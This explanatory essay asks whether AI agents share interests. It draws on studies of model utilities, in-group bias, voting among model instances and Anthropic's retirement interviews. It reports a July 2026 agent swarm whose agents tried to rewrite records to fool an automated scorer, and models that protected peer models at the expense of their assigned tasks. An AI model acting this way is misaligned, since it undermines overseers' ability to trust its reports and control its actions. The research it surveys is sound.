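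CBS News defines an AI swarm as a group of AIs that work together to accomplish a shared goal, which assumes that such groups can have shared goals, the point in dispute. The newsletter Understanding AI mentions critics who think "swarm" makes a neutral technical development sound frightening or alive. It keeps the word because the agents were mostly clones, which describes their origin but not their goals.

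Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the OpenAI agents were a tribe rather than a swarm in the strict sense. In a swarm, each member reacts to its neighbours, as birds do in a flock, and no one leads or follows a shared script. People in a tribe have common norms, make sacrifices for the group and build institutions that keep it going. Morris finds all three in the agents' holds and vetoes, their risky experiments and their signed messages.

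Morris's description explains D's appeal to precedent, which has no equivalent in a flock of birds. But the rush to join the attack looks more like a swarm, since hundreds of agents changed direction when they saw others do so. Morris also makes the sacrifices sound greater than they were. He mentions an agent that persuaded others that they had "nothing left to lose", but if they believed this, volunteering required little devotion. He compares the agents' attempts to rewrite their records to people managing their reputations, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents aimed these attempts at the automated scorer and very rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people.

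Morris suggests that these behaviours emerged in the same steps as in human evolution. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned from human writing, which describes vetoes, deadlines and codes of honour in detail, so they could adopt such institutions within days without having to invent them.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says that the agents "built an organization" with a sprawling hierarchy and a new boss. There were certainly chains of delegation, but the boss had limited control, since it sent a tenth of the assignments and its orders reached three in ten workers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) stays closer to the record, describing days of coordinated work by agents acting on their own. It asks what similar agents would do if someone deliberately gave them a problem worth solving.

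These pictures imply different ways to stop such a group. If the board had been one mind or a strict hierarchy, removing its leaders should have ended the project, but other agents carried on after the main coordinators stopped. Morris expects a swarm to follow a few planted agents anywhere, whereas a tribe with rules about authority should notice them. The signed messages suggest that the agents were beginning to guard against impostors, but the agents adopted them only on the last day that Wijk and colleagues studied. Even then, a planted agent could have signed its own messages, posted orders and waited to see who obeyed.

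## Whether AI models have interests in common

Most of the agents in the July attack were copies of one model, so their shared goals are unsurprising. It is less clear whether AI models in general, including those that rival companies train separately, have common interests that differ from people's. Researchers have asked models what they prefer and tested whether models favour one another.

Suppose two models, M and N, would each rather stay in service than go into retirement. Their preferences are similar. If M would also rather keep N in service than an equally useful program that isn't an AI model, M has a bias towards its own kind. M and N have a common interest only if the same outcome is better for both. With uᵢ(x) for model i's utility from outcome x, the models have a common interest in x over y if

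uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for every model i.

If one company runs both M and N, and each model prefers to be kept, they have a common interest when the company can afford to keep both but are in conflict when it can keep only one. A common interest doesn't require a joint goal, because M and N could both gain from a policy without knowing about each other. People may share the interest too, since almost everyone would prefer that no asteroid hit the Earth.

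### A utility function for a language model

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to find out what 23 language models prefer. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and showed each model two at a time. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers usually sent each prompt ten times, and they swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

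They assumed that a model's utility for outcome x varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The model then prefers x to y with probability

P = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

The function Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Φ(0) is 50 percent and Φ(1) is 84 percent.

Suppose every variance is ½, so that the square root of the sum of any two is 1. A model chooses a kayak over $10 in 84 percent of trials, which puts the kayak 1 point above the money. It chooses a horse over the kayak in 69 percent of trials, which puts the horse half a point above the kayak. The horse is then 1.5 points above the $10, so before that comparison is tested, the utilities predict that the model will choose the horse 93 percent of the time. If it chooses the horse only half the time, this scale doesn't describe its preferences.

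Mazeika and colleagues tested such predictions on answers they had not used for fitting, and found that accuracy rose with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle like those majority voting can produce. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

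*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted, on average, 94.4 percent of the answers that had not been used to fit them, so the good fit was not limited to the models of 2024. But the paper also reports that the models' preferences failed to work as incentives, so a utility function can predict a model's answers to a questionnaire very well and still be a poor guide to what the model will work for.

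### When the answer depends on the question

The most disputed finding in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale that had it as the midpoint.

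Mazeika and colleagues agree that a forced choice can hide indifference. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, but it doesn't help if an almost indifferent model always picks the same option, whatever the order.

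A "No preference" answer may not reflect the model's actual preferences either, because developers train models to avoid ranking nationalities. An experimenter could keep the neutral option and ask GPT-4o to choose between saving nine Americans and saving one Japanese person. A model that values all lives equally should save the nine. If GPT-4o chose the Japanese person, tie-breaking could not explain the answer, and if it chose "No preference", it would probably be avoiding the question.

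Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for a number instead of the answer's full text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than countries typically differ. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same across seven languages, with typing errors, and in the middle of long programming tasks. But every variation still asked the model to choose between two options, so its ranking may be stable in that format and disappear in others.

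Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences stay coherent as one option improves. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers saving a forest to some other outcome should also prefer saving a larger forest to that outcome. When models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time. But when they compared all seven versions with the same unrelated statement, their support rose or held steady at every step from least to most desirable only about 60 percent of the time.

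A model fails this test if it chooses version 4 in ten of twenty trials and version 5 in nine, although a difference of one trial may mean little. It passes if it gives the same answer to all seven versions, even if it ignores the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80 percent, but its choices changed unusually little from one version to the next. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering raised its score from 41 to 59 percent but also made clear upward trends less common. With and without reasoning, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than GPT-5.4, so Ajayi and colleagues found no support for the claim that larger models are more coherent.

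The models were most consistent about saving lives and species, and least consistent about religion and personal freedom. If their preferences are this inconsistent on some subjects, researchers should look for common interests one subject at a time.

### Whether models are becoming alike

Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. More capable models had more similar lists, even when the models came from different companies. The researchers suspect this is because companies train their models on much of the same text.

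Part of the trend could come from better measurement. Random variation in two models' answers makes their preferences look less alike than they are. If r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, then roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ · r₂).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.9 both for a pair of small models and for a pair of large ones. If the small models' answers have a reliability of 0.5 and the large models' answers have a reliability of 0.9, researchers would observe correlations of 0.45 for the small pair and 0.81 for the large pair. The large models would look much more alike even though they had not converged. Researchers could check for this by measuring each model twice and correcting for the difference between its two results.

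Even perfect similarity would not show a common interest, because many of the outcomes begin with "You". If M and N both rank "You receive $500,000" near the top, each is ranking an outcome in which it gets the money itself. To test for a common interest, an experimenter would have to name the recipient and ask M how it ranks N receiving the money.

The convergence result also lacks a comparison with people. If models resemble one another because they learned from human writing, they may resemble people for the same reason. In a separate experiment, one small Llama model's answers agreed with those of a simulated assembly of American citizens on 73 percent of questions before any retraining. But another Llama model generated the citizens' answers, so the figure is weak evidence about actual Americans.

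There is less evidence that models converge in what they do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied models' choices between real tasks instead of their stated preferences, and found that models diverged when they could act freely. It also cites Buchanan and Foster (2026), who found that every model they tested avoided economic risk, but to very different degrees. Two models that avoid risk could therefore disagree about whether a particular bet is worth taking.

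### A shared taste for model-written text

If models preferred other models' work, that would be more direct evidence that they favour their own kind. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito et al., 2024; final version 2025) had models choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that the final study covered 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 films. Five models wrote descriptions, and the same five chose between each of these and the human version, with each pair shown in both orders.

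All five models favoured model-written product descriptions much more than human judges did.

| Who wrote the product description | How often the five models chose it over the human version | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 to 95% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55 to 76% | 29% |

Most people preferred the human version, which makes it harder to argue that the models wrote better advertisements. But the models may have been responding to the text's style rather than its author.

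Żatuchin reanalysed the data to test whether models favoured their own writing over other models'. He compared cases where a model judged its own descriptions with cases where it judged another model's. Each model appears equally often as writer and judge in both groups, so a difference between the groups cannot arise because one model writes better or another favours model-written text more. For products, models chose their own description over the human version 78.8 percent of the time, and another model's description over the human version 77.5 percent of the time.

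Across all three sets, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study had a 97 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 5 points, so a large advantage is unlikely for these five older models. Żatuchin asks readers to bear in mind that his company sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. Others can repeat his calculation from the published counts.

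Familiarity could explain why the models share this preference. Żatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Models that learned from similar data should find the same phrases predictable, and so favour one another's writing without recognising its source. An experimenter could test this by asking people to imitate a model's style and models to imitate a person's. If the judges chose by style regardless of who wrote the text, a person could benefit from the bias by learning to write like GPT-4.

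This preference could still hurt people. *AI-AI Bias* warns that models could discriminate against humans if companies let them make important choices, and a shop that used a model to select products might drop sellers who wrote their own descriptions. But a model in the experiment gains nothing when it picks GPT-4's description, so the result doesn't show that the models have an interest in common.

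### Labels, habits and loyalty

In other experiments, researchers tell the models who belongs to which group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how often a model switched to that answer.

| Label on the majority | How often the model adopted its wrong answer |
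|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| AI assistants, like the model | 17.4% |
| Human participants | 11.8% |
| The model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% |

The models followed other AIs more than people, but a meaningless division into blue and green groups had a larger effect. The AI label may therefore work mainly as a sign of being on the same side. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, most of the group effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

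An agent can also favour its group because it is copying the other members. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two arbitrarily named groups and had them divide points. When an agent had to give away all ten points, a group label alone typically made it give about 6 more to a member of its own group than to an outsider. When it could keep points for itself, the difference fell to about 2. Agents that had watched their group favour its own members then did the same, even with strangers who had the same label. With all fifteen OpenAI models, agents that had watched their group favour the other group did that too.

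Some of the newest models showed almost no favouritism. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always split the points evenly after playing with other agents. But Astra responded strongly when Chen gave it an invented history of favouritism. A developer who finds no group bias in a new model should therefore test it again after it has seen other agents take sides.

Some models favour themselves, which could divide them as easily as unite them. In one experiment in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models chose the option associated with themselves 65.6 percent of the time. If two models each favour themselves, their preferences will conflict when they compete.

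*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports behaviour that looks more like loyalty. All eight models in the study sometimes acted to protect another model at the expense of their assigned task, although nobody had told them to. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the models might be imitating human behaviour, avoiding harm to others in general, or showing "something resembling AI solidarity".

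These explanations predict different results if a person or a valuable archive replaces the other model. A general aversion to harm should make a model protect the person at least as readily, while solidarity between AIs should make it protect the other model more. The models protected cooperative partners more than uncooperative ones, which suggests they were partly responding to the other model's behavior. The help OpenAI's agents gave one another in July 2026 was mostly between copies, so it can't settle the question.

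### Who gets a vote

So far this section has treated each model as one member of the supposed group, but a model runs as many instances and can play many characters. When Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The same model can therefore produce almost unrelated preferences, depending on the character it plays.

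*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a signal in two models' activations that predicted which tasks they preferred. The signal changed sign when a model took on an evil persona. The preferences people attribute to a model may therefore belong to the character its developer trained it to play by default, such as a helpful assistant.

The result of a vote among AIs can depend on whether each instance, each model or each character gets one vote. Suppose 100 instances of model W prefer policy A, while single instances of models X, Y and Z prefer policy B. Suppose also that X, Y and Z are versions of one company's assistant, trained to have the same character.

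| One vote for each | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 100 | 3 | A |
| Model | 1 | 3 | B |
| Trained character | 1 | 1 | Tie |

If the vote is meant to answer a factual question, the 100 instances should count for much less than 100 separate judges, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Discounting them is harder to justify if the vote concerns their interests. Identical twins each get a vote, even if they always agree, because the result will affect each twin's life. An instance of W may also have something of its own at stake, such as its task or its remaining computing budget. But W's operator can add voters at will just before a vote by starting more instances, which twins can't do.

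Counting models removes that advantage, but a company could then release ten slightly different versions of X and claim ten votes. Counting characters would require someone to decide how different two assistants must be to count as separate characters, and a developer could change the count by rewriting a prompt.

### Copies of options and copies of voters

In 1987, the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed *independence of clones*, a condition on how voting rules treat copies of an option. Options are *clones* if no voter ranks any other option between them. The condition requires that adding or removing a clone never changes whether the winner is one of the clones or, if it isn't, which other option wins.

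Suppose five of nine voters prefer A to B, so A wins. Someone then proposes A2, which is almost the same as A, and two of the five slightly prefer it to A. Under plurality, B now wins with four first-place votes to A's three and A2's two. Under instant runoff, A2 is eliminated, its two votes go to A, and A still wins by 5 to 4. Instant runoff satisfies Tideman's condition, but plurality does not.

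The Borda count violates the condition in the opposite direction, by favoring options that have copies. If someone instead proposes B2, which every voter ranks just below B, the five supporters of A rank the options A-B-B2 and the other four voters rank them B-B2-A. B then wins with 13 points to A's 10, although most voters still prefer A.

Tideman's condition is useful when AI agents can propose options as well as vote. If each of W's 100 instances proposed its own version of policy A, a voting rule that satisfies the condition would neither split their support nor give them an advantage for proposing so many versions. But the condition doesn't limit the effect of copies among the voters, so under instant runoff the 100 instances would still outvote X, Y and Z by 100 to 3.

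A similar condition for voters would require that the result stay the same when someone joins who has the same ranking as an existing voter. This condition is too strong. With two options there are only two possible rankings, so a rule that also treats the options equally would have to declare a tie whenever anybody disagreed, even if a thousand different people preferred one option and a single person preferred the other.

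So someone has to decide which voters are copies before the vote. The organisers could give W a single vote and let each instance cast a hundredth of it. W's operator then couldn't gain votes by starting more instances, and the instances could still disagree. But a company could still gain votes by releasing more versions of its model. The organisers could also give less weight to voters whose answers are similar, but this would penalise models that agree because they are right, and it would give a model a reason to vote against its real preference.

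### Asking a model before it retires

Anthropic has begun to ask its models for their preferences directly. It has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and interviewing each model before retirement. In a pilot interview, according to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement, and asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had become attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure for the interviews and published a support page for users.

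Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic kept it available to paying users and gave it a blog after it expressed interest in sharing its reflections. The company has not promised to do whatever a model asks. It describes documenting preferences and considering "low-cost responses" in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that context can shape a model's answers in these interviews.

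An instance in an interview is like one person in an opinion poll. It is not an authorised voice, in Pettit's terms, because the other instances have not agreed to let it speak for them. However, its answer may be better evidence about the other instances than one person's answer is about a country, since all the instances share their training.

Repeating the interview with separate instances would show how widely they share a request. If 60 instances received the same questions and all made the same request, Anthropic could be fairly confident that at least 95 percent of instances would make it in that setting. If the true share were 95 percent, 60 identical requests would occur less than 5 percent of the time. But the result would not show what an instance would ask for in the middle of a programming task or while playing another character. To find that out, the interviewers would have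 to vary the setting, the wording and the order of the questions, and include "no preference" among the answers.

Sonnet 3.6's requests also provide little evidence of an interest that models have and people lack. The support page was for users. Standard interviews would mostly affect later models, so that request might express concern for them, or it might just be a helpful assistant's response to being asked for feedback. Anthropic could test for such concern by asking models from other companies to choose between, for example, better interviews for retiring models and something each had earlier said it wanted for itself. If most of them chose the interviews, and did so again when the experimenter reworded the question, that would be better evidence of concern for other models than any single interview.
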